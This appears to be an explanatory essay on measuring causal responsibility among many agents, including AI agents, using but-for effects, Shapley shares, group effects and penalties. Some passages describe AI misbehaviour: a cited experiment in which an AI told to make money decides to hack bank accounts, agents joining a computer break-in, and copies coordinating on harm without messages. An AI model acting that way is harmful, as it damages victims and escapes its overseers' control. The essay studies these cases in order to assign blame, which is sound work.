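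A gets four times B's Shapley share for twice the waste because A's waste alone can kill the fish, while B's can do so only when combined with another plant's. The Shapley shares also depend on the lethal dose, while the proportional shares don't. Each plant's Shapley share is 1/3 if the dose is 5 kg, because any one plant is enough, and also if it is 35 kg, because all three are necessary. B's owner could fairly complain about paying as much as A's under these equal splits, and A's owner could complain about the 2/3.

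The two rules disagree because of the threshold. If harm grows in proportion to the total, or to the square of the total, they agree even for unequal contributors. In the crowded trade, for example, under either rule a fund that sells $200 of shares is assigned exactly twice as much of the harm as a fund that sells $100.

Proportional shares are much easier to calculate because they need only the recorded quantities, whereas Shapley shares need the harm from every combination of agents, including many that never occurred. But proportional shares work only if all the contributions are measured in the same unit. Suppose version (c) has an alarm that would have closed every valve, and an eleventh agent blocks it. The blocker released 0 kg, so its proportional share is 0. In a random order of the 11 agents, the blocker adds the whole harm if at least eight plants come before it, which has a probability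 of 3/11. Its Shapley share is about 0.27, and each plant's is about 0.07.

Chockler and Halpern suggest adjusting the degree of responsibility for unequal contributors by giving each one a weight. The degree becomes

w/(w + W)

where w is the agent's own weight and W is the smallest total weight of others that would have to change for the agent to become pivotal. In version (d) this gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, which still add up to more than 1.

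Their example doesn't work as intended. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and say that weights would assign more to the larger load. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition each person has a degree of 1. The weighted formula also gives 1 to both, because W is 0. It gives them different degrees only if either load alone would have broken the porch.

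The shares also depend on what counts as one agent. Sempere imagines a government vaccination programme that reaches 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government is a single agent. If the government is instead ten bodies, all of them necessary, the share falls to about 45,000, although the charity does the same work. In version (c), a company that owns three of the ten plants has a share of 3/10 if the analyst counts each plant as an agent and 3/8 if the analyst counts the company as one. The fifth step deals with this choice.

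### Blame when the agent was uncertain

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. For an agent that had to act without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before it acted.

In the firing squad from the third step, the marksman with the only live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his own rifle is blank has a degree of blame of 0, even if he fires the fatal shot.

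That last result would reward ignorance, so Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what the agent should have known. Their example is a doctor whose patient dies from a well-documented side effect of a drug. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what he believed, but high based on what he would have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. For an AI agent, an investigator could start with the information in its inputs and add whatever a routine check would have revealed.

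The next table applies the definition to one agent in version (c) when each of the other nine releases its waste with probability p.

| Probability p that each other agent releases | Expected marginal effect | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

An agent that is sure the fish will die anyway has an expected effect of 0 but still has a degree of blame of 1/3. This makes it harder for an agent to escape blame by overstating how likely the others are to act. But the degree of blame still shrinks with more agents. With 20 agents that are all certain to release 2 kg each, it is 1/13.

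Investigators may also be uncertain, after the harm, whether an agent caused it. In a case that Chockler and Halpern take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs $300, so the spraying adds $30 of expected harm. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1 in 3, which suggests a payment of $100. The two figures are consistent because a 30 percent chance of paying $100 also costs Joe $30 on average.

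### Two answers to two questions

Sempere published his case for Shapley values on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Donors there often estimate their but-for effects, and Sempere argues that this leads groups to make worse choices. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a but-for effect of 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so both would choose the joint project, even though it produces 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, which favors the separate projects.

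Critics replied that the but-for effect is correct but should not be added up across people. Alice's effect of 15 is the difference between the world with her donation and the world without it, and Bob's is the same. Their joint effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which neither donates. It is also 15, and the definition does not imply that it should equal the sum of their individual effects, 30.

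They also pointed out that choosing the option with the larger Shapley share can lead to a worse outcome. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. Her Shapley share is still larger if she goes elsewhere, but the total is then 5 units lower than if she had joined him.

The same dispute arises for a harm in a modified version (a), where each of the two agents can put its 20 kg in the river or in its own pond. In the pond, the 20 kg would do 0.4 units of harm.

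| Where the waste goes | Total harm | But-for effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the river | 1 | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| One in the river, one in a pond | 1.4 | 1 (river), 0.4 (pond) | 1 (river), 0.4 (pond) |
| Each in its own pond | 0.8 | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |

If the other agent is certain to use the river, this agent should use it too, because switching to a pond would raise the total harm from 1 to 1.4. An agent that minimises its but-for effect will correctly choose the river, while one that minimises its Shapley share will choose a pond. But if both agents are free to choose, two that minimise their Shapley shares will both use ponds and do 0.8 units of harm in total. Two that minimise their but-for effects can both stay in the river and do 1 unit, because neither can reduce the total by switching alone.

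So the critics are right when one agent is choosing what to do and the others' choices are fixed. Sempere is right that but-for effects can't divide a total after the fact, and that a group can do badly if each member considers only its own but-for effect. His stronger claim, that agents who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, fails when some of them have already committed. A compromise is to treat such commitments as part of the environment and calculate Shapley shares only among agents that still have a choice. If only one agent still has a choice, its share is its but-for effect.

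Another error is to multiply a voter's chance of being decisive by the voter's Shapley share of the victory. This discounts the vote twice, because the chance of being decisive already accounts for all the cases in which the vote changes nothing.

### What courts have done

A court may not need to divide the harm to compensate a victim. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same instant, and that either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2, which might suggest that each should pay $50. But under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American tort law, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

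They also quote the legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't decrease just because another wrongdoer caused the same injury. That principle conflicts with the efficiency property, which requires the shares to add up to 1, so the average share must shrink whenever another contributor joins.

Holding one contributor liable for the whole harm is much harsher when there are thousands of contributors. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse. Two of the images showed a victim who sought nearly $3.4 million from him, mostly for lost income. Her losses came from knowing that a great many strangers were viewing the images, and they would have been about the same if Paroline had never seen them.

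The Supreme Court held that the defendant had to pay something even though his but-for effect was practically zero, but that he did not have to pay for everything. It told trial courts to order an amount that fits the offender's relative role in causing the losses and is neither severe nor token. They should consider how many offenders contributed, including those the police will probably never catch, how many images the defendant had, and whether he passed them on or helped to make them.

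The Court offered these as rough guides rather than a formula. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that nobody could calculate one offender's part, so the statute allowed no award. Justice Sotomayor also dissented, but she would have made Paroline liable for the whole loss.

An equal division would have come close to the token award the Court wanted to avoid. With 10,000 offenders, for example, each would have owed $340. In 2018, Congress kept the test of relative role but set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant. In theory, the payments no longer have to add up to the loss, though the law stops a victim from collecting more than she lost.

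In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the energy company RWE in Germany for a proportional share of the cost of flood protection. He feared that a melting glacier would cause the lake above the city to flood his house. He originally claimed that RWE had produced 0.47 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the 18th century and asked the company to pay about €17,000, the same percentage of the cost of protective works.

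The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025. It accepted in principle that German property law can make a large emitter pay for protection against climate damage, even on another continent, in proportion to its share of emissions. But the evidence didn't show enough danger to this house. The court put the chance that a flood from the lake would reach it within 30 years at about 1 percent, and found that the water would be too shallow and slow to damage it. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger.

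A proportional share suits emissions better than it suits the river, because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. The emissions case also avoids one of the problems in *Paroline*, because researchers can estimate global emissions much more reliably than anyone can count undiscovered offenders.

### Agents whose actions have uncertain results

These divisions require the analyst to know what would have happened with each combination of agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to agents whose actions only make an outcome more or less likely.

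In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If a car brakes, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, so they crash. To calculate the shares, Mu and Najib hold some cars to what they actually did and assume that the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely:

- If both cars do what they did, the probability of a crash is 1.
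- If only the second car brakes, it is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, it is 0.2.
- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car's share is the average of what its failure to brake adds in the two possible orders, (0.6 − 0.12) and (1 − 0.2), which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24 by the same method. The first car's share is larger because its brakes would have worked better. Together the shares come to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 goes to neither car because they couldn't have avoided that risk. Their but-for effects, 0.8 and 0.4, add up to 1.2, more than the whole crash.

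The assumption that other agents do their best to prevent the harm has a large effect on the shares. Suppose version (b) includes a third agent that could have closed both valves but did nothing. The harm then depends on all three agents behaving as they did, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility, and the bystander gets as much as a plant that released 10 kg. Some people would accept that for an agent whose job was to watch the valves, but not for one that merely had access to them.

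Mu and Najib prove that their shares satisfy efficiency (for the avoidable part of the risk), symmetry and the null-player property. Additivity does not always hold if "adding" two outcomes means that either one occurs. For instance, the cars are certain either to crash or not to crash, so neither car is responsible for that combined outcome, although either may have some responsibility for the crash.

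They also claim that an agent's share can't fall when the analyst widens an avoidable outcome. Version (d) is a counterexample. Plant A, the largest polluter, has a share of 2/3 for a total of at least 15 kg but only 1/3 for a total of at least 5 kg. The second outcome is wider because any river that contains at least 15 kg also contains at least 5 kg.

### The cost of the calculation

An exact Shapley calculation requires the harm for every possible group of agents, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents and more than a billion for 30. Mu and Najib show that their version needs a modest amount of memory, but their algorithm still goes through every group one by one.

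Identical agents need no such calculation, because symmetry gives them equal shares. For agents that differ, an analyst can draw random orders and average the results. With 10,000 random orders, the typical error for a share of 1/10 in a threshold harm is about 0.003. Small shares need more orders. Estimating a share of 1/1,000 with a typical error of a tenth of its size takes about 100,000. In each order, about ten runs of a simulation are enough to find which of a thousand agents crosses the threshold, so the estimate takes about a million runs. A formula like the river's can easily be run that many times, but a simulated market of language-model agents would need a great deal of computation.

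The degree of responsibility is easy to calculate in the river, where the analyst only has to count the contributions that make up the surplus. In a complicated system, finding the smallest set of changes can be extremely slow. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, calls the full calculation intractable for all but very small systems. It becomes manageable for real systems if the analyst looks only for causes whose degree is above some cut-off. But like the fixed percentage in the third step, this cut-off can exclude every contributor in a large group.

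### How people assign blame

Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility matches the way people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". One experiment behind this claim is Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the Blame* (2010). Each participant and three computer players counted triangles in complicated diagrams, and one of three rules combined their four answers into a team result. After each round, participants rated how responsible each player was. Their ratings changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models the researchers tested.

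A measure that fits people's judgments in a counting game may not fit their judgments of serious harms, where intentions matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The system then decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, and the average blame was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

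If the theft needed both the instruction and the hacking, each party has a but-for effect and a degree of responsibility of 1, and a Shapley share of 1/2. None of these measures explains the gap in blame. Part of the explanation may be that participants didn't think both were equally necessary. On average, they put the likelihood of the loss at 16 out of 100 without the AI and 38 without the user.

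But that can't explain the results of the next experiment. In one condition, the user told the AI to hack the accounts and the AI obeyed. Participants thought the loss was about as likely without the AI (22) as without the user (24), yet they gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the same order and a human carried it out. The human hacker got 87 points, compared with 47 for the AI that did the same thing. This breaks the symmetry property, because two agents in the same causal position got different amounts of blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction.

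The ratings also don't behave like portions of a fixed total. In the first experiment, the two parties' average blame added up to about 123 points. When Carro and Lagnado later described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the components got 70 and 79 points. The user, who had asked only for money, got 28, down from 50 in an earlier group that read about a single AI, so total blame rose to 177.

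Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. If people were dividing a fixed amount, the AI's ratings should have fallen too.

These experiments used one fictional crime and mostly tested chains of events, not harms with several sufficient causes. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work in which people reduced each agent's responsibility when several agents overdetermined an outcome, as both the degree of responsibility and the Shapley share would. In the experiment with two components, the user did the same thing in both stories but got little more than half as much blame when the AI had two parts instead of one. This is a different problem for anyone who asks a jury or a panel to set the shares.

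## Fifth step: judge a group, or all copies of one model, as a single unit

In version (c) of the river, no single agent could have saved the fish by refraining, but any three of the ten could have if they had all refrained. The group effect of a set of agents is the harm they would have prevented if all of them had refrained. Here it is 0 for any one or two agents (even without two, the other eight still release 16 kg) and 1 for any three.

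An analyst finds a group effect the same way as a but-for effect, but removes the whole set at once. Like but-for effects, group effects don't add up to the total harm. The ten agents form 120 different groups of three, each with a group effect of 1, so these effects sum to 120, while the total harm, the death of the fish, is 1.

### The gap between a group and its members

An analyst can compare the effect of the whole group with the sum of its members' but-for effects:

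gap = (effect of the whole group − sum of single effects) / effect of the whole group

| Case | Effect of the whole group | Sum of single effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) two agents, 20 kg each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) two agents, 10 kg each | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (c) ten agents, 2 kg each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten agents, harm in proportion (10n) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ten agents, harm speeding up (n²) | 100 | 190 | −0.9 |
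| Ten agents, harm levelling off (20n − n²) | 100 | 10 | 0.9 |

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, use this statistic to investigate harm done by groups of AI agents.

If the gap is close to 1, an investigator who examines the agents one by one will find almost none of the harm. If the gap is negative, the agents' individual effects add up to more than the total harm. A gap of 0 can mean that harm is proportional, but it can also mean that one agent was decisive and the rest were not. For example, if one plant releases 16 kg and two others release 2 kg each, only removing the large plant saves the fish.

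The gap doesn't show how large the surplus is. If a hundred agents release 2 kg each, the gap is still 1, but 93 of them would have to hold back to save the fish. The size of the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is therefore also worth reporting.

### Two agents that score 0 for a collision

The same problem appears in a measure designed for vehicles and robots. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, score an agent by how far it reduces another agent's safe moves. Write V for the range of safe moves the other agent actually has, and V₀ for the range it would have had if the first agent had done what people normally expect. The score is then

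(V₀ − V) / V₀

with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it is never 0. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and takes away 30 percent of the pedestrian's safe moves, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot more room, and scores −0.1.

In another example, an agent stands still between two others that both accelerate towards it, leaving it no safe move. Each approaching agent scores 0, because if it had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the agent in the middle. George and colleagues say they designed the score for individuals and that such cases call for a measure of group responsibility.

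They already calculate a second number that is close to a group score. It compares the middle agent's actual safe moves with those it would have had if everyone else had behaved as expected. Here that number is 0, so the other two agents together took away all of its safe moves. The group effect is 1 and both individual scores are 0, which gives a gap of 1.

The score can also rise before it drops to 0. Suppose a pedestrian has ten safe moves and a robot blocks three of them, for a score of 0.3. If another agent is already blocking five of the other seven, the robot blocks three of the remaining five and scores 0.6. If the other agent is already blocking all ten, the robot scores 0 for the same manoeuvre.

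### Wrong as one of a set

Parfit defended judging acts as a group in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On his principle, an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In one of his cases, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person makes the victim worse off, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway, but together they do. Parfit also condemned the harmless torturers described in the second step for what they do together.

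The principle needs a rule about who belongs to the group. If the two polluters in version (a) and a third agent that books train tickets had all acted differently, the fish would have lived, but the third agent had nothing to do with their death. Parfit's answer was that the people who together do a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This leaves out the ticket agent, because the two polluters could have saved the fish without it.

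The principle works well in version (a), but version (c) has 120 equally small groups of three. If belonging to any one of these groups is enough, the principle covers all ten agents, just as Halpern's modified definition makes each agent part of a cause. If there has to be a single smallest group, the principle covers none of them.

Björn Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that this approach uses the wrong comparison. To find out whether the two shots made a difference, we should ask what would have happened if they had not both occurred. The smallest change from what happened is to remove one shot, and the victim then still dies. Parfit's rule instead removes both shots. Petersson concludes that the pair doesn't make the victim worse off in the usual sense, and he would rather give up the group principle than the idea that harming someone means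 making them worse off.

This objection is stronger against a theory of harm than against a measurement. The group effect explicitly compares the actual world with one in which the whole set refrains, and that comparison has a definite answer. But Petersson's argument means that an analyst needs a reason to remove the whole set instead of one member. A good reason is that a single decision controls every member.

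Following the principle can also increase the harm when an agent can't influence the others. In the fourth step's pond example, the total harm rose from 1 to 1.4 when one agent moved its waste to a pond while the other kept using the river. Using the river makes an agent one of a pair that together kill the fish, but switching alone would do more damage. Parfit said only that such an act may be wrong, so he could allow an exception here.

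### Responsibility when nobody is answerable

Jiang and Naumov handle the same cases without blaming groups. First-order responsibility is responsibility for the harm itself, and second-order responsibility is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible for the harm. If no one has second-order responsibility either, an agent that could have prevented that gap has third-order responsibility, and so on.

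Suppose factories A, B and C each have 20 kg of waste, 15 kg kills the fish, and the factories decide in that order, each knowing what the earlier ones did.

| What happens | First-order | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | – | – |
| A holds back and B dumps | nobody | B | – |
| A dumps | nobody | nobody | A |

If B dumps, C can no longer save the fish. B couldn't have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because C might have dumped anyway, but C would then have been responsible for any deaths. If A dumps, neither B nor C can save the fish or prevent a situation where no one is to blame, so responsibility goes back to A.

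Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower. They see this as an advantage over group responsibility. When A holds back and B and C dump, the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths is those two together, and each can blame the other, whereas second-order responsibility falls on B alone.

That advantage disappears in version (c). If the ten agents decide in turn and all release their waste, none is first-order or second-order responsible, but the first eight are third-order responsible. If the eighth had held back, the ninth could have made the tenth answerable by holding back too. The ninth had only one agent after it, so holding back alone would not have been enough. Eight agents therefore share the responsibility and the last two have none, although all ten released the same amount.

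The order of decisions can sometimes settle who is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives the example of a dance team that needs a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour, with the same three colours available to each dancer. If Ann, the only woman, chooses after both men, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the judges disqualify the team. But no order ensures that someone is responsible when a prisoner needs both a clemency board and a governor to spare him. If the board refuses first, the governor can't save him, and the board could not have guaranteed his survival by agreeing, so neither is responsible for his death.

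A designer can avoid gaps by giving one agent control. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study decisions in which each agent knows all the earlier moves. They prove that someone is responsible for every possible outcome only if every course of events includes a point where one agent can dictate the result. On the river, this agent could control a gate downstream of all the plants.

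Their condition is stricter than most people would need, because it requires someone to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. In version (b), either agent could have saved the fish, so someone is always responsible for the deaths even though no one controls a gate.

### One policy, ten acts

In AI research, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. If all ten agents in version (c) run the same policy of releasing their waste, each act has a but-for effect of 0. But if the developer had given them a policy of holding back, all ten would have held back and the fish would have lived, so the policy has a but-for effect of 1.

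This is an ordinary but-for comparison that removes the developer's decision instead of one of the ten acts. That decision caused all ten acts. It also provides the reason that Petersson's argument requires, because if one decision settles all ten acts, the realistic alternative to ten releases is no releases rather than nine.

The comparison makes three assumptions:

- The agents really do run the same policy.
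- Someone could have changed it.
- Nobody else would have done the damage instead. If the plants would have switched to a rival's model that also released the waste, the policy's effect would be 0 too.

The copies don't have to behave identically. Suppose the policy is to release with a certain probability, and each copy decides independently.

| Probability that each copy releases | Chance that the fish die |
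|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the developer lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 for every copy, the risk falls by 0.25. If the developer lowers it for only one copy, the risk falls by less than 0.02. A fault that looks minor in tests of one copy can therefore matter a great deal when the developer sells ten copies.

When the agents run several different models, each policy's effect depends on how many copies it has.

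| Copies of each model | Effect of each model's policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 4, 4 and 2 | 1, 1 and 0 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 0 each | 0 |

With five models, removing any one policy again changes little or nothing. The methods in the third and fourth steps still apply, but to policies instead of agents. For instance, each of the five policies contributed to the deaths, and each has a Shapley share of 1/5.

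### Can one copy choose for all ten?

It is less clear whether a copy should think of itself as choosing the policy. Suppose each copy in version (c) can save its owner €1,000 by releasing its waste, the fish are worth €1 million, and the copies are certain to make the same choice without communicating.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its act would cause. If the other nine copies release their waste, the fish will die whatever this copy does, and if they hold back, one release of 2 kg is harmless. Either way, this copy saves €1,000 by releasing its waste. All ten copies reason this way and release their waste, which saves €10,000 in total and kills fish worth €1 million.

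Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If one copy of a model holds back, that is evidence that the other copies do too, so on this theory it should hold back.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach the same answer with a different argument. They say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Since all ten copies compute the same function, the choice is between ten releases and none.

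David Lewis discussed a similar case in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis considered prisoners so alike that one's choice is good evidence of the other's. He still thought betrayal was rational, because neither prisoner's choice influences the other's. His opponents reply that prisoners who think like this predictably end up worse off than prisoners who don't.

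Both alternatives to causal decision theory also have difficulties. If a copy reads a log showing that the other nine have already released their waste, it can no longer learn anything about their choices from its own. Evidential decision theory then gives the same answer as causal decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It could be running a different calculation, or the same one in a different notation. A similar question arises when two companies give the same AI model different instructions or extra training.

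An assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the developer's decision has an effect of 1 even on a purely causal view. But the dispute matters to anyone who expects copies to restrain themselves. Ten copies that reason causally may all release their waste, even if each cares about the fish. Copies that see themselves as choosing for all ten could avoid that result, but the same reasoning could also let them coordinate on something harmful without exchanging messages.

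### Copies that agree only sometimes

Copies of one model often receive different information, and many models choose their outputs partly at random, so the copies may agree only some of the time. To see how this changes the results, suppose that all ten agents make the same choice with probability r and otherwise choose independently. In both cases each agent has a 0.5 chance of releasing its waste, so r is also the correlation between any two agents' choices.

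| r | Chance that the fish die | Expected effect of one release, others' choices held fixed | Risk if this agent releases minus risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Causal decision theorists would use the third column and evidential ones the last. The two columns are equal when the agents are independent. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the evidential figure is more than twice the causal one.

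The second column doesn't depend on any theory of choice. Every agent releases its waste half the time in every row, but the chance that the fish die is about nine times as high with perfect correlation as with none. The causal figure falls to 0, so a penalty based on an agent's expected marginal effect would shrink as the group became more dangerous.

Correlation between agents can lower the risk of harm. If each agent releases with probability 0.9, the fish die 93 percent of the time when the agents are independent and 90 percent of the time when they always agree. Correlation raises the risk most when the harm requires several agents to act the same way at once and independent agents would rarely do so.

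### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. It adds that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others.

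The reason given there is that many people with different intentions write to Claude, not that copies of Claude choose alike. The harms from these separate conversations mostly add up. If one user in 1,000 would misuse an answer, the expected harm is a thousandth of a misuse per reply, or one misuse per thousand replies. Judging the replies separately would therefore give the right total, which isn't true of the ten releases in the river.

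Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement, partly because its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". It also asks Claude to think of itself as "one (perhaps many)" of the many hands that people have needed to seize power illegitimately. One soldier who refuses to fire on protesters may change nothing, but if every copy of a model refuses, the attempt could fail.

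Anthropic also lists the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions as one of several factors in weighing a possible harm, and gives freely available information as an example. Counterfactual impact is a but-for effect, with the usual weakness that if five companies' models would all answer a dangerous question, each has little impact.

### Evidence that different systems fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree about 33 percent of the time. Part of the difference may be because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

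Models with the same provider or architecture tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect less than it seems to, particularly if everyone buys the best models. These results come from test questions and résumés, so they don't measure how closely the same models would agree when trading or running a plant.

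The danger for a job applicant is that every employer's system makes the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screening model with the same criteria, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same 50 percent rejection rate in both cases.

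Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure shared failures by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if they failed independently. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found that some users clearly tended to get wrong results from every available system. When one system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

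Correlation makes ten rejections much more likely, but each employer's but-for effect is still 1, because an applicant with ten rejections would have had an offer if any one employer had decided differently. The gap is therefore −9. This is the reverse of version (c), where nobody could have prevented the harm alone.

Agents can also take part in the same harm without all behaving alike. Suppose 700 of 1,200 agents took part in breaking into a company's computers. These counts don't show whether fewer agents would have been enough. If any 100 would have been enough, removing one of the 700 would have changed nothing. But if the rest depended on something one agent did, removing that agent could have prevented the breach.

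### Which acts to count together

A practical rule is to count acts together if one decision could have changed them all. A company that owns three of the ten plants is a single contributor. An owner who divides 20 kg among a thousand agents is responsible for the full 20 kg, even if each agent's release is too small to matter.

The rule can put the same act in more than one unit. If ten plants with different owners all use one developer's model, the developer's decision has an effect of 1 and each owner's has an effect of 0. The owners still contributed under the tests in the third step, so the developer's effect doesn't clear them. If one operator runs all ten plants and could have told the agents to hold back, the operator and the developer each have an effect of 1, and adding the two would count the same fish twice.

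The rule doesn't cover models from different companies that act alike because they learned from similar data. No single company could have changed how all the models behaved, unless one supplier sold the data to all the companies. An analyst can still calculate the models' group effect, but it measures what the companies could have achieved by agreeing to act differently, so it can't be used to decide which company to penalise.

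## Sixth step: turn the measure into a penalty that changes behaviour

A charge can be a fair share of the harm and still do nothing to prevent it. Suppose that in version (c) of the river, each release is worth 2 to the agent that makes it, because it saves the cost of treating the waste, and the fish are worth 10. Seven releases leave the fish alive and produce a net gain of 14, the highest possible. If all ten agents release, they gain 20 but kill the fish, so the net gain is only 10.

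An agent that expects the other nine to release gains 2 by releasing too, so only a charge above 2 will deter it. A charge for its but-for effect is 0 and a charge for an equal share of the harm is 1, so both are too low. A charge in proportion to its degree of responsibility, which is 1/3, comes to 3.3, and a charge for the whole harm is 10, so either would stop it.

### Which outcomes are stable

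An outcome is stable if no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows what each agent that releases would pay. An agent that holds back never pays, and nobody pays if seven or fewer release, because the fish survive.

| Charge on each agent that releases | If 8 release | If 9 release | If 10 release | Stable number of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 or 10 |
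| Equal share | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1 | 10 |
| Degree of responsibility × 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 | 7 |
| Whole harm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Under the but-for charge, seven releases are stable because an eighth agent would owe 10 if it joined. Ten are also stable because nobody owes anything, so nobody has a reason to stop. Eight are unstable because any of the eight agents would rather stop than pay 10, and nine are unstable because the one remaining agent can join without owing anything. The charge can therefore protect the fish or leave them to die, depending on how many agents release at the start.

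An equal share of the harm never exceeds 1.25, so each agent gains by releasing, no matter what the others do. The fish therefore die every time, even though the harm is divided fairly.

Under the last two rules, when eight or more agents release, each of them does better by stopping, so the only stable outcome is seven releases. Neither rule determines which seven agents get to release, and agents that choose at the same time could easily end up with six or eight releases.

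If all ten agents release anyway, the penalties under these two rules also total more than the harm of 10, at 33.3 and 100 respectively. The agents pay nothing if the threat of the penalty stops them from releasing.

### When a charge deters too much

A charge larger than an agent's but-for effect can stop a release that it would have been better to allow. Suppose nine of the ten plants lie across a border, where the charge doesn't apply, and all nine release. If the charge stops the tenth, the fish still die and the total falls from 10 to 8.

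It can also happen when releases are more valuable. If each is worth 5, the best outcome is for all ten agents to release and the fish to die, which gives 50 − 10 = 40, compared with 35 for seven releases. A charge for the whole harm still limits the agents to seven.

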